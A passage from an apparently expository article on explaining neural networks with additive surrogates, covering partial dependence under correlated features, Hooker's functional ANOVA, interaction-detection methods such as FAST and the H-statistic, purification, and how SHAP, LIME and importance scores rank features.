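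1. Subtract the average prediction from each curve, so that cⱼ(v) = PDⱼ(v) − E[f], and let g = E[f] + c₁(x₁) + … + cₚ(xₚ). If the features are independent, knowing xⱼ gives no information about the others. Fixing xⱼ in every case then gives the same average as selecting the cases that already have that value, so PDⱼ is E[f | xⱼ].
2. Now take the average of the error f − g over all cases with a given xⱼ. The average of f is E[f] + cⱼ(xⱼ). The average of g is the same, because the other curves average to zero. So the error averages to zero at every value of every feature, and it is uncorrelated with any curve in any single feature.
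3. Let a be any other additive model. The difference g − a is itself a sum of single-feature curves, so it is uncorrelated with the error f − g. The squared error of a is therefore the squared error of g plus the mean of (g − a)², which cannot be smaller than the squared error of g.

With independent features, then, a surrogate distilled from plenty of data should learn the network's partial dependence curves. Reweighting the curves cannot improve the fit, because the result would still be an additive model. The proof also shows that the curves leave out interactions. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) calls partial dependence "blind to the higher-order interactions" in which a feature takes part.

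### When the features are correlated

Step 1 fails if the features are correlated, because knowing one then gives information about the others. If f is additive everywhere, its partial dependence curves still add up to f exactly, however strong the correlation. But if f has interactions and the features are correlated, the curves can be badly wrong.

For example, let z₁ and z₂ be standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.9, and let f = z₁z₂. The partial dependence curve for z₁ is z₁ times the average of z₂, which is zero. The same holds for z₂, so both curves are flat and their sum has an R² of zero. The best additive surrogate, however, reaches an R² of 0.99, because z₁ and z₂ are usually close to each other and their product is therefore close to (z₁² + z₂²)/2, which is a sum of single-feature curves. With a correlation of 0.5, the best additive surrogate would reach 0.64.

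This surrogate would pass almost any fidelity test, and it represents the network as a sum of two U-shaped effects. For a patient with z₁ = 2 and z₂ = −2, the surrogate predicts about +4 and the network predicts −4. Such patients are extremely rare at this correlation, so they hardly affect the fidelity score.

Correlation can also lead an additive surrogate to credit a feature that the network ignores. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, the network outputs x₁x₂, and a third feature x₃, also +1 or −1, equals x₁x₂ in a random 90 per cent of cases. The best additive surrogate is 0.8x₃. It has an R² of 0.64, ranks the unused feature first and gives zero weight to the two that determine the output. An analyst could not detect this by checking the correlations between features, because every pair has a correlation of zero. Hidden layers could easily contain similar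 relationships, because hidden units combine the outputs of other units.

Giles Hooker proposed a decomposition for correlated features in 2007. It splits f into a sum of terms, weighting each region by how much data it contains, and requires each term to be uncorrelated with any function of only some of that term's features. For instance, the pair term for x₁ and x₂ cannot contain anything that a function of x₁ alone or x₂ alone could express. Under fairly mild conditions on the data, exactly one set of terms meets these requirements, and when the features are independent, it is the ordinary functional ANOVA.

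In the example with the unused feature, Hooker's decomposition puts all of f into the pair term for x₁ and x₂ and gives x₃ zero. It gives zero to any feature that the network ignores, which is an advantage over fitting an additive surrogate. But for the product of two closely correlated features, its main effects are the U-shaped curves, and the pair term has only 1 per cent of the variance. This is because the decomposition counts as an interaction only what single-feature curves cannot express on the data as distributed, and here those curves can express nearly all of the product.

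Molnar and colleagues describe the trade-off behind this. Methods that change one feature independently of the others are "true to the model" because they show how it responds, but they test it on combinations of features that rarely occur, where its output may be meaningless. Methods that respect the correlations between features are true to the data, but some of them show effects for features the model does not use. A few techniques aim to be true to both, for instance by changing a feature only within subgroups of the data. Changing one feature independently comes closest to showing what a network relies on.

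*Interaction Decomposition of prediction function* (2024) points out that the variances of the terms also no longer sum to the total variance, because terms with different features can be correlated. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) extends Hooker's work and derives replacement indices for main effects and interactions.

### How additive are trained models?

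Hooker's terms used to be hard to compute. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) found an explicit set of building blocks for them, polynomials divided by the density of the data, so the terms can be estimated by regression on the model's predictions. They tested this on six public datasets, training a neural network with three hidden layers on each. On three of them, main effects alone reproduced the network's predictions with an R² of 0.88 (Californian house prices), 0.94 (census incomes) and 0.89 (superconductors). On the other three, they added pair terms and got an R² between 0.91 and 0.99.

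Ferrere and colleagues conclude that their models are highly additive. The true shares may be a little higher than these figures, because the method introduces its own error. On the house prices, it achieved an R² of only 0.94 when rebuilding a model that is additive by design. However, main effects in Hooker's sense can absorb interactions between correlated features, so an R² of 0.9 does not mean that 90 per cent of what the network does is additive.

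Their results on bike rentals show the ranking problem in real data. When they ranked the network's eight features by the average size of their main effects, the day of the week came sixth, with 2 per cent of the total. When ranked by SHAP values, it came third, with 10 per cent. If features are independent, SHAP splits each interaction equally among the features involved. The day of the week matters mainly through its interaction with the hour, as in Tan and colleagues' bike data, so a chart of main effects misses most of its influence.

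An equal split does not always correct the ranking. In the four-feature example, x₃ and x₄ each get half of their joint term, an average of 0.75 each, so they still rank below x₂, which gets 1.

A model can be mostly additive over a population and still depend on an interaction in a particular case. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2019) trained a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. It gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96 per cent chance of survival. To explain this prediction, they fixed his features one at a time and recorded how the average prediction changed. Fixing sex first lowered it by 19 points. Fixing class and then age gave −7 points for second class and +81 for being two, while fixing age and then class gave +27 for being two and +48 for second class. Second class therefore counted against the boy in one order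 and was the main factor in his favour in the other, whereas an additive model would give the same contributions in either order.

Gosiewska and Biecek then looked for such interactions in 5,600 explanations, covering 28 datasets and four models. They report finding them in about 71 per cent of the explanations, but the counts in their tables come to 36 per cent. The figure is 51 per cent for random forests and 15 per cent for boosted trees with a single split each. Those boosted trees are additive and should have no interactions, and Gosiewska and Biecek attribute these false detections to correlated features. The evidence suggests that interactions are common in individual predictions, but the study does not give a reliable rate.

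### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer turned their theorem into a test. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, one should be able to predict the model's output from it. They take one curve per feature from an explanation method, add the curves together, fitting only a constant, and measure how well the sum matches the model's output on cases held back from training.

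Selbæk and Hammer applied this to four methods. Partial dependence and ALE (accumulated local effects) provide curves directly. ALE follows the prediction as a feature moves through a series of narrow intervals, using only the cases already in each interval. SHAP and LIME give one number per feature for each case, so Selbæk and Hammer sorted the cases by the feature's value into 20 groups and joined the group averages into a curve. This averaging removes most of the information about interactions that individual SHAP values contain.

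The study used 13 real datasets, among them medical, wine and spam data, and 9 synthetic designs in which they controlled the strength of the interactions and the correlation between features. On each they trained a random forest, boosted trees, a neural network and a support vector machine, and they repeated everything over 20 random splits. These are the averages for the real data:

| Explanation | R² against the model | R² after refitting the weights | AUC against the outcomes |
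|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.895 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | 0.845 |

The curves carry information about the models. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, which kept its overall size but destroyed its shape, the R² for SHAP dropped from 0.80 to −0.42. They also skipped the explanation methods and averaged the model's own predictions within the 20 groups. With refitted weights, that gave an R² of 0.78, slightly below every method except LIME. Plotting average predictions against each feature is therefore enough to get most of the score.

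SHAP's advantage over partial dependence depends on correlation between features. On the five synthetic designs with independent features, where the theorem applies, SHAP was slightly worse every time, by 0.005 on average. On the real datasets, it was better 12 times out of 13, by an average of 0.096.

Refitting the weights takes little computation and can indicate that features are correlated. It cannot help when features are independent, and in the synthetic designs without correlation it changed the neural network's R² by at most 0.3 per cent. It raised the R² by 18 per cent when the correlation between all the features was 0.6, and by 59 per cent when it was 0.85. Tree ensembles gained much less. Selbæk and Hammer suspect, but have not tested, that this is because a tree's output stays within the range it learned, whereas a neural network can produce extreme values for feature combinations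 absent from its training data, which distorts its partial dependence curves.

Correlation also stops the R² of the summed partial dependence curves from being an upper limit. On the real data, 48 per cent of the results for the other three methods exceeded this R². An analyst who finds a low R² therefore can't tell whether the model has strong interactions or the curves are distorted.

Selbæk and Hammer also tested some standard measures of explanation quality. They damaged each explanation by adding noise to its curves or shuffling them, then counted how often each measure rated the intact version as better. A good measure should do so nearly every time, while a useless one would do so half the time.

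| Measure | Prefers the intact explanation to a noisy one (most noise) | Prefers it to a shuffled one |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Selbæk and Hammer's R² | 98% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 96% | 35% |
| Sparseness | 36% | 29% |
| Complexity | 34% | 28% |

Sparseness and complexity usually gave the damaged explanation a better score than the original. Both favour explanations that concentrate on a few features, and noise tends to inflate some features at random. Infidelity handles noise well, but Selbæk and Hammer think it mainly measures the size of the effects, which shuffling does not change. They acknowledge that damaging curves may favour measures like their own, and they do not claim to have beaten faithfulness correlation. Even so, a measure that gives a shuffled explanation a better score than the original is not measuring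 faithfulness.

Curves with a high R² of their own can still rank features incorrectly. The curves of the four-feature surrogate would have an R² of 0.82, slightly above the SHAP average on real data, but would put x₂ in the wrong place in the ranking.

### Explaining additively or fitting additively

Selbæk and Hammer conclude from their theorem that explaining a complex model with one curve per feature gives up the same information as fitting an additive model in the first place, which bears on whether to use a surrogate at all. Their AUC figures agree well with this. The SHAP curves predicted the outcomes with an AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.900 for an additive model fitted directly to the outcomes, 0.883 for a linear model, and an average of 0.917 for the black boxes.

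Explaining the complex model with an additive surrogate and fitting an additive model directly to the outcomes give exactly the same curves if the features are independent and the complex model has learned the true average outcome for every combination of features. If the complex model has learned a false pattern, the surrogate's curves will show it but the directly fitted curves will not, which is useful to someone auditing the model.

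But curves that describe one model correctly can misdescribe another. Suppose one hospital scores its patients with 3x₁ + x₂, and a second uses the full network but prints the curves of 3x₁ + x₂ as an explanation. Doctors at both hospitals see the same chart and lack the same information about x₃ and x₄. The first hospital's scores are less accurate than the second's, but its chart is correct because x₃ doesn't affect its scores. The second hospital's chart shows x₃ having no effect, when flipping it would change every patient's score by 3. A lender that explained its network this way would send some applicants reasons for refusal that leave out what decided their case.

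Selbæk and Hammer themselves note that the black box keeps its interactions and can still use them to predict, which they take as an argument for the black box. Rudin would use an interpretable model instead, but they say their results "lean the other way", since a black box with an explanation keeps the extra accuracy and loses little of what an additive model would have shown. However, the reason for choosing the black box is its extra 0.017 of AUC, which comes largely from interactions, so the explanation's curves cannot show the source of most of that gain.

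Selbæk and Hammer also seem too confident that correlation does little harm. They estimate that it lowers R² by 1 to 2 per cent for typical tabular data, based on synthetic features with a correlation of 0.3. On their real datasets, refitting the partial dependence curves raised R² from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of 15 per cent, though correlation may not account for all of it. They also left out the telescope data that Tan and colleagues used, because the partial dependence curves for one model did so badly that they dominated the averages. They admit that this removed their clearest real example of the failure their theorem describes.

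Neither the additive model in the comparison nor the explanations had pair terms. In the four-feature example, adding one term for x₃ and x₄ would make the surrogate exact and its ranking correct, but the analyst would have to pick that pair from the six possible ones.

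## Can the missing interactions be found and added?

Four features form six pairs. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and a hidden layer of 768 features has 294,528 pairs. Nobody could read a GA2M with a term for every pair, so adding the missing interactions to a surrogate first requires a fast way to guess which pairs to include.

### How an EBM chooses its pairs

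EBMs use a procedure called FAST, from Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*. An ideal method would fit a flexible two-feature function to the additive model's errors for every pair, keep the pair that helps most, refit the whole model and start again. That takes far too long on large datasets, so FAST uses the crudest function that can still detect an interaction:

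1. Fit one curve per feature and freeze the curves.
2. Subtract the model's predictions from the target. The remainder, or residual, contains the interactions and any noise.
3. Sort each feature's values into a few bins with equal numbers of rows. Lou and colleagues used eight.
4. Take a pair of features and cut each one's range in two. The cuts divide the rows into four quadrants, and the average residual in each quadrant serves as the prediction there.
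5. Add up the squared errors. Try every position of the two cuts (49 combinations with eight bins) and keep the lowest total as the pair's score.
6. Do the same for every pair, rank the pairs, and fit full terms for the best ones to the residual.

Tables of running totals give the four averages for any position of the cuts, so the program needs to go through the data only once per pair.

In the four-feature network 3x₁ + x₂ + 1.5x₃x₄, the residual is 1.5x₃x₄. For x₃ and x₄, the quadrant averages are +1.5 and −1.5, and the error falls to zero. For the other five pairs, every quadrant averages zero, so FAST ranks x₃ and x₄ first. FAST does worse on finer patterns. If the residual alternates between +1 and −1 over two features in a 4×4 chessboard pattern, the best two cuts explain only a ninth of its variance, and a weaker interaction with a simpler shape can rank higher.

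Lou and colleagues tested FAST on an artificial function with 11 interacting pairs, using 10,000 rows. Its top ten pairs were all correct, but it ranked the eleventh below a false one. The whole run took about ten seconds, while the slowest method they tried took almost a week and found all 11. On harder functions, with 100 features and 1,000 interactions, FAST needed at least a million rows to reach an average precision above 0.7. (Average precision is 1 when every true pair ranks above every false one.)

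Better accuracy is only weak evidence that the chosen pairs are the right ones. On a real dataset with 5,000 features, adding FAST's top 1,000 pairs cut an additive model's error rate from 3.95 to 2.91 per cent, but adding 1,000 random pairs cut it to 3.53. Both reductions are uncertain, since the rates varied by about half a percentage point between runs.

Correlated features produce false pairs. If x₁ interacts with x₂, and x₃ closely follows x₂, then x₁ and x₃ will seem to interact as well. In a test with a correlation of 0.95, FAST listed such a false pair. The term for that pair shrank quickly once the model fitted all the chosen pairs together, which suggests that the fitted terms are a better guide to real interactions than the initial ranking.

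### Interactions in the data and interactions in the network

FAST finds interactions in the target the analyst chooses. If the target is the true outcomes, it finds interactions in the data, which is what a medical researcher wants. An auditor needs the interactions the network uses, so the target has to be the network's predictions.

For example, the true outcome might be 3x₁ + x₂ + 1.5x₁x₂ while a badly trained network computes 3x₁ + x₂ + 1.5x₃x₄. FAST picks the pair x₁ and x₂ when it is run on the outcomes. If the analyst adds that pair to a surrogate of the network, the fit sets the pair's term to zero. The surrogate's R² stays at 0.82, and x₃ and x₄ still get no importance.

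Searching the network's predictions also makes the need for a million rows less of an obstacle, because the predictions contain no noise and the network can label as many rows as the analyst can supply or generate.

### Testing the network directly

An analyst can also look for interactions without fitting a surrogate first. Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu introduced the H-statistic for this purpose in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008). It compares the model's partial dependence on two features together with the sum of the two separate curves:

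H²ᵢⱼ = Σ (PDᵢⱼ − PDᵢ − PDⱼ)² / Σ PDᵢⱼ²

Each PD has its mean subtracted, and the sums run over the rows of data. H is 0 if the two effects add up. It is 1 if the features have a joint effect but no separate ones, like x₃ and x₄ in the example.

Because H is a ratio, a large value does not mean the interaction matters. If the last term of the network were 0.01x₃x₄, H would still be 1. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) describes a simulation in which H missed the real interaction and gave its highest scores to pairs of features with no effect on the outcome. Dividing by a number close to zero probably inflated the noise in those scores, and using the numerator alone would avoid this. H is also slow to compute. With 1,000 rows, each pair takes about a million predictions, so 4,950 pairs take about five billion. Since partial dependence uses unrealistic combinations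 of correlated features, H can also detect interactions in regions with hardly any data.

Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, avoid predictions altogether. Their method, neural interaction detection, starts from the fact that two features can interact only if their paths through the network meet at some hidden unit. It scores a pair by adding up, over the units s of the first hidden layer,

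zₛ × min(|wₛᵢ|, |wₛⱼ|)

where wₛᵢ is the weight from feature i to the unit. To get zₛ, one multiplies the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output and adds up the products, which gives an upper limit on the unit's influence. The formula uses the smaller of the two weights because a unit that ignores one feature cannot combine it with another.

This is fast, but weights alone do not show what a unit does on real inputs. The AND unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂) both give their pair a score of 1, although the second only adds the features if they are never negative. The method also misses interactions between features that are first combined in a later layer. *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks* (2022) points out that neither this score nor H has a threshold above which an interaction counts as strong.

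On ten artificial functions, the method scored an interacting pair of variables above a non-interacting pair 92 per cent of the time on average, compared with 87 per cent for a slow tree-based method and 76 per cent for a statistic that uses partial dependence. Tsang and colleagues trained the networks with a penalty that pushes unimportant weights towards zero, so interactions may be harder to detect in an ordinary network.

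They also counted a pair of features as a true interaction if the two interacted in the function that generated the data, whether or not the network had learned it. One function contained √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), which some of the networks approximated with a separate parabola for each feature. The method found little interaction among these features. The test counted this as an error, although the method may have described those networks correctly.

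### Second derivatives

If two features do not interact, the slope of the prediction in one of them does not depend on the other, so the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ is zero everywhere. In a ReLU network, this derivative is zero almost everywhere even if the features interact strongly, because the network is linear within each region where the same units are on, and its slopes change only at the boundaries between regions. For example, the slope of the AND unit in x₁ is 0 on one side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 and 1 on the other. The mixed derivative is therefore zero on both sides, and the interaction appears only at the line itself.

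A common remedy replaces each ReLU with SoftPlus, log(1 + e^(βx))/β, which rounds off the corner. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, object that rounding every unit inside the network has uneven effects on its output. They smooth the output instead, by averaging it over random shifts δ around the input. If the shifts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each direction, a result called Stein's lemma gives the second derivative of the smoothed network as

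average of δᵢ × (slope of f in xⱼ at x + δ) / σ²

The program therefore needs only ordinary slopes. It checks whether the slope in xⱼ tends to be steeper when the shift raises xᵢ. The result depends on how widely the analyst smooths. On the crease of the AND unit, the formula gives 0.28/σ, which is 2.8 for a σ of 0.1 and 0.28 for a σ of 1. Far from the crease, it gives almost zero.

Torop and colleagues used these derivatives to predict the network's outputs near a given image. Their predictions were closer than those from SoftPlus in all 18 comparisons, across three image datasets. This is better evidence about what the network uses than a test against the function that generated the data. However, the result describes only one input at a time. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of features, reaching about ten billion for a typical ImageNet photograph.

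*Second Glance* (Shahid, Rahulamathavan and Dogan, 2024) trains a second network to predict the first one's slopes, then differentiates the second network. It validates this method by comparing the signs of the resulting interactions with those SHAP found in a different model. The signs agreed 45 per cent of the time on one dataset and 50 per cent on the other, no better than guessing.

### Pairs from a tabular foundation model

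In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (April 2026), Jia, Singh and colleagues take their interactions from TabPFN-2, a tabular foundation model that is better at finding patterns than an EBM. They give it the training table. For each row, a program hides different sets of features, up to 500 times, and records how the prediction changes. It then looks for a short formula that explains those changes, which shows which features act jointly on that row. The interactions found in the most rows become terms in an EBM.

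They compared this method with FAST and seven other ways of choosing interactions on 35 regression and 44 classification datasets, allowing the EBM between one and eight interactions. Their method had a mean rank (1 is best) of 3.52 by average error on the regression tasks, and FAST had 4.64. For classification, the mean ranks by F1 score were 3.05 and 3.81. The advantage was largest when the EBM could have only one interaction (1.82 against 3.56 in regression) and small with eight (4.23 against 4.91). FAST was slightly ahead by AUC when the EBM could have five or six interactions.

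Ranks don't show how much accuracy improved. In the one case that Jia and colleagues describe in detail, predicting the prices of 1,538 used Fiat 500s, the R² was 0.860 with their terms and 0.851 with FAST's. Part of the gain may come from larger terms, because their method could also choose groups of three or more features, which FAST cannot. All the datasets had fewer than ten features, and therefore at most 36 pairs, so the results don't show how well the method would search thousands of pairs, where a good guess matters most.

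It finds TabPFN-2's interactions, including any that TabPFN-2 gets wrong. But the program that hides features needs only a model's predictions, so an auditor could run it on a hospital's own network instead.

### Purification

Finding the right pair does not settle how to divide the credit between the pair's term and the two single-feature curves. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show that one can move an effect from the pair term to the curves, or back, without changing any prediction. All four of these models compute AND exactly, on inputs that are 0 or 1 with equal chance. The numbers are average absolute contributions, the EBM's default importance score:

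| Version of AND | x₁ | x₂ | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it in the pair term | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Curve for x₁ only, corrected by the pair term | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Curve for x₂ only, corrected by the pair term | 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Purified | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second version starts with x₁ and subtracts 1 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. It ranks x₁ first and gives x₂ no curve, while the third version does the opposite. Both would get the same score on a fidelity test.

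Purification makes the split unique by leaving in the pair term only what single-feature curves cannot express. It treats the pair term as a table. The first version's table, with a row for each value of x₁ and a column for each value of x₂, is

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0 | 1 |

The row averages are 0 and 0.5. The algorithm subtracts them from the rows and adds them to the curve for x₁. The column averages are now −0.25 and +0.25, and the algorithm moves them to the curve for x₂ in the same way. The remaining table has +0.25 where the inputs agree and −0.25 where they differ, so every row and column averages zero. Finally, the algorithm moves the average of the curve for x₁ into the model's constant. If the data are spread unevenly across the table, the algorithm weights the averages and repeats the steps until nothing is left to move.

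Purification produces the functional ANOVA, so its result depends on the population. If each input is 1 in 90% of cases, the purified scores for AND are 0.16 for each curve and 0.03 for the pair term. Lengerich and colleagues found that the choice of weights can change real curves considerably.

Purification can have a large effect. In boosted trees trained on Californian house prices, the term for latitude and longitude put the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean before purification. EBMs need less correction because they fit the curves before the pairs. Even so, in a GA2M that predicted deaths in intensive care, purification clearly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney measurement, but barely changed the curve for age. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead build the purity condition into the training of their additive model, pureGAM.

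A purified model can still mislead someone who reads only its curves. In the four-feature example, the curves for x₃ and x₄ are correctly flat after purification because all of their influence is in the pair term. A feature ranking has to count that term for both features.

### More terms or simpler terms

Adding pairs can only improve the best possible fit to the network, but each pair is another heat map to read. InterpretML's default is five pairs per feature. That covers every pair in a table with up to 11 features, but for a table with 30 features it means 150 heat maps in addition to 30 curves. In the stroke study, the language model's surrogates had higher fidelity than the analyst's but about three times as many terms. The maps are even harder to use with unnamed deep features, because a doctor can't judge whether feature 17 and feature 212 should interact.

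Koike (2026), in *BAM*, simplifies the terms instead. In a bivariate additive model, each term is a single smooth hill or dip over two features, with an adjustable centre, height, tilt and width. Training chooses the features for each term. In a model of who survived the Titanic, one hill is centred on women in first class and raises their predicted chance of survival. Koike compared models of 15 such terms with EBMs on six datasets:

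| Task | Measure | EBM without pairs | BAM, 15 terms | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | typical error | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| Californian house prices | typical error | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 |
| Wine quality | typical error | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
| Titanic survival | AUC | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| Census income | AUC | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes | AUC | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.831 |

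On bike rentals, where interactions are strong, 15 simple terms closed about two thirds of the gap between the EBMs with and without pairwise interactions. On four of the other five datasets, they did slightly worse than the EBM without pairwise interactions. Koike describes this performance as comparable to that of standard additive models, which is fair for the classification tasks but slightly overstates the result for house prices.

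These models have two weaknesses as surrogates. First, a hill over sex and class is much like an AND, so it mixes main effects with an interaction, and its height measures neither. Second, the training is sensitive to its random starting point. Koike ran it ten times and kept the best fit, but another run might choose other pairs. He fitted all the models to true outcomes, so the errors do not measure how closely hills could copy a network.

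### Interactions among three or more features

Pair terms can miss an interaction completely. Suppose a network outputs x₁x₂x₃, where each feature is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance. The third feature flips the sign of any pair's joint effect half the time, so every quadrant average in FAST is zero and the pairwise H-statistic detects no interaction. The best GA2M is a constant with an R² of zero, even though flipping any feature reverses the sign of the output. Some methods save time by testing a group of three features only if its pairs look strong, and they would miss this interaction too.

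Neural interaction detection can find larger groups because it does not average over the other features. At each hidden unit, its candidates are the two features with the largest weights, the top three, and so on. With 100 features, each unit gives 99 candidates, far fewer than the number of possible groups. Tsang and colleagues then added the best candidates to an additive model until it predicted about as well as the network. Two pairs were enough for Californian house prices, while bike rentals required 12 interactions with an average of 4.7 features each. Distinguishing images of the letters A to M from N to Z required one interaction among all 16 features, which is no easier to read than the network.

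A group of three features can be readable if one of them has only a few values. In the Fiat 500 data, Jia and colleagues' method picked out latitude, longitude and whether the car was a sport model, which takes two maps, one for sport models and one for the others. Sport models were cheapest in the north-east, where other models were most expensive. With eight bins per feature, a group of three takes eight maps. A group of five takes 512 maps, with 32,768 cells in total for the data to fill.

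An analyst who cannot display these interactions can still estimate how much they matter. If the features are independent, a GA2M with every pair misses exactly the share of the network's variance that comes from interactions among three or more features. A feature's total effect can exceed what its curve and pair terms account for by at most this missing share, as with a plain additive surrogate. The limit also holds if the surrogate has only some of the pairs, because the missing share then includes the omitted pairs.

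## Can the surrogate's ranking of features be trusted?

A surrogate can rank features wrongly even if the network has no interactions for it to miss. One reason is that different importance scores can rank the same model's features differently.

### One model, three rankings

Suppose a surrogate adds 2 points to a stroke patient's risk score for drowsiness, 3 points for a failed swallowing test and 10 points for a rare clotting disorder. Half of the patients are drowsy, half failed the test and one in fifty has the disorder, all independently. The surrogate does not use the data's feeding tube column, which matches the swallowing test in 95 per cent of patients.

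The EBM's default score is a feature's average absolute contribution. Permutation importance shuffles one column among the patients and measures how much the error rises. Leave-one-covariate-out, a form of ablation, deletes the column, refits the model and then measures the rise in error. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, describe these last two and several other scores. In the example, the three scores give three different orders:

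| Feature | Average contribution | Rise in squared error after shuffling | Rise in squared error after deleting and refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swallowing test | 1.50 | 4.5 | 0.43 |
| Drowsiness | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Clotting disorder | 0.39 | 3.9 | 1.96 |

The clotting disorder has the lowest average contribution because 98 per cent of patients do not have it. It ranks higher on the other two scores because squaring gives extra weight to the few patients whose predictions change by 10 points. The swallowing test drops from first to last after refitting because the model can use the feeding tube instead.

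Shuffling is the best of the three methods for judging what a model relies on, because it changes the input but not the model. Ablation without refitting replaces a feature's contribution with its average. In an additive model, this raises the error by exactly half as much as shuffling does, so both methods rank the features in the same order here. Refitting the model without a feature is useful for a different question, such as whether a hospital could stop recording a measurement.

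Many scores also depend on random samples, so running the same program twice can give two different top-five lists. Goldwasser and Hooker propose a test that checks whether the highest score exceeds all the others by more than chance would explain, then compares the second highest with those below it in the same way, and stops at the first failure. The ranks that pass all match those that unlimited sampling would give, with a probability the analyst chooses, such as 90 per cent. The test cannot show that the score is a good measure of reliance.

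### SHAP and LIME against known answers

LIME explains one prediction with a local linear model, while SHAP divides the prediction among the features. To compute a feature's share, one reveals the patient's features one at a time and records how much the expected prediction changes when feature j appears. The share is the average change over all possible orders:

φⱼ = average over orders of [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

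Here S is the set of features revealed before j, and v(S) is the average prediction when those features keep the patient's values and the others vary. The shares add up to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average one. With 30 features there are about a billion possible sets, so the software uses a sample of them. The common version, KernelSHAP, estimates all the shares at once by fitting a weighted linear regression.

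The true contributions of features in an ordinary network are unknown, so Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested explanation methods on models whose contributions they could read from a formula. They generated 2,000 random formulas with 2 to 1,024 features, of which up to 95 per cent were unused. Some formulas included interactions between two or three features. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, partial dependence, MAPLE (which fits a local linear model to similar training cases) and SHAPR (a version of SHAP that allows for correlated features).

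These methods give one number per feature, but an interaction involves several features, so Carmichael and Scheirer added up the numbers for all the features linked by an interaction and compared the sum with the true total. This test is lenient, because a method can divide an interaction's effect wrongly between two features and still get a perfect score.

Every method's errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP remained the most accurate. Some methods often failed to produce an explanation. SHAP explained 91 per cent of the formulas, partial dependence 82, MAPLE 80, SHAPR 40 and LIME 39. LIME seemed to improve as features were added only because the formulas it could still explain were the simpler ones.

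Carmichael and Scheirer also trained models with an additive structure on real data. The table gives the average cosine distance between the true and estimated contributions. This distance is 0 when the two lists of contributions are proportional and 1 when they are unrelated.

| Model explained | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, GAM | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.340 |
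| House prices, neural network | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| Credit applicants, GAM | 0.003 | not run | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.795 |
| Credit applicants, neural network | 0.001 | not run | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.761 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.660 |

SHAP's near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because SHAP must recover each feature's curve when a model is a plain sum of curves. In such a model, revealing a feature changes the expected prediction by the same amount regardless of the order in which features are revealed. Interactions between features are a harder test, and SHAP's average distance was 0.49 for the formula x₁ + e^x₄ + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁.

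Some of the bad scores may also overstate the explanation methods' errors. For an additive model, a feature's partial dependence curve is its true curve plus a constant, the average of the rest of the model's output. Carmichael and Scheirer describe a correction for such constants in SHAP but none for partial dependence, so the constant may explain much of partial dependence's error. For LIME, they multiplied the slope by the feature's value to get a contribution, which can be wrong even if LIME finds the slope exactly. For the curve x² at x = 1, the slope is 2, so this method gives a contribution of 2, but the true contribution is 1.

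Carmichael and Scheirer also checked whether the methods that best reproduced a model's predictions (fidelity) gave the most faithful contributions. The rank correlation between fidelity and faithfulness ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 across the models. These figures are rough because there were so few methods to compare, but they don't justify using fidelity as a substitute for faithfulness. Carmichael and Scheirer answer the question in their title with a nuanced "no", and they expect worse results on ordinary networks, which have more interactions.

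In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues ran a similar test on a model that ranks search results. The model was a sum of 100 small neural networks, one per feature. They compared KernelSHAP with several versions of LIME that differ in how they generate artificial inputs. Their own versions did best in most cases, but no version of LIME was faithful in every case. The results depended on how many artificial inputs a method used and on whether the document being explained was second or tenth in the search results. Because the model had no interactions between features, a surrogate's failure to capture interactions cannot explain these results.

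### Many surrogates fit equally well

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which Leo Breiman called the "Rashomon effect". Rudin uses the effect as a reason to expect that an accurate and readable model exists. It also means that other models that fit about as well as the surrogate may rank the features differently.

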